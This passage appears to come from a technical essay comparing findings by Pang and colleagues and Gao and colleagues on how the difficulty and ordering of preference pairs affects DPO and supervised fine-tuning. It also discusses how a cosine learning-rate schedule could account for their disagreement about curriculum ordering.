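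Pang and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs still contain valuable signals. But supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected response, so it learns from the text of the chosen response and not from the comparison. If both responses are good, either is a reasonable example to imitate, whichever the judge picked. Supervised fine-tuning on the difficult pairs, rather than discarding them, mainly improved the length-controlled win rate, and they note that it counteracts overly long answers.

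One of their robustness tests provides better evidence that the choice of pairs matters. They moved the most difficult tenth of the pairs into the DPO stage and used the next most difficult tenth for supervised fine-tuning instead. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4 to 8.7, slightly below plain DPO, and the raw win rate fell from 36.7 to 30.3. This was a single run, and the test doesn't distinguish between two possible causes of the drop: using DPO on the most difficult pairs, or no longer imitating their chosen responses.

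The most ambiguous pairs have identical ratings, so their labels are arbitrary. Training with DPO on 2,000 such pairs lowered Llama's raw win rate from 10.2% to between 6% and 8%, but raised Mistral's from 1.2% to about 2%.

### Does the order of the pairs matter?

Training on easy pairs before difficult ones is a form of curriculum learning. The two groups disagree about its value. Gao and colleagues found that the easiest pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones, but Pang and colleagues found that sorting improved the results even when DPO eventually used all the pairs.

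The learning rate, which Pang and colleagues lowered along a cosine curve, could explain this difference. If one such curve covers the whole run and ends at zero, the second half of the steps accounts for 18% of the total learning rate, and the last tenth for less than 0.2%. The model would then barely train on the most difficult pairs if they came last, so sorting would have nearly the same effect as filtering. An experiment with a constant learning rate could separate the effects of sorting and filtering.
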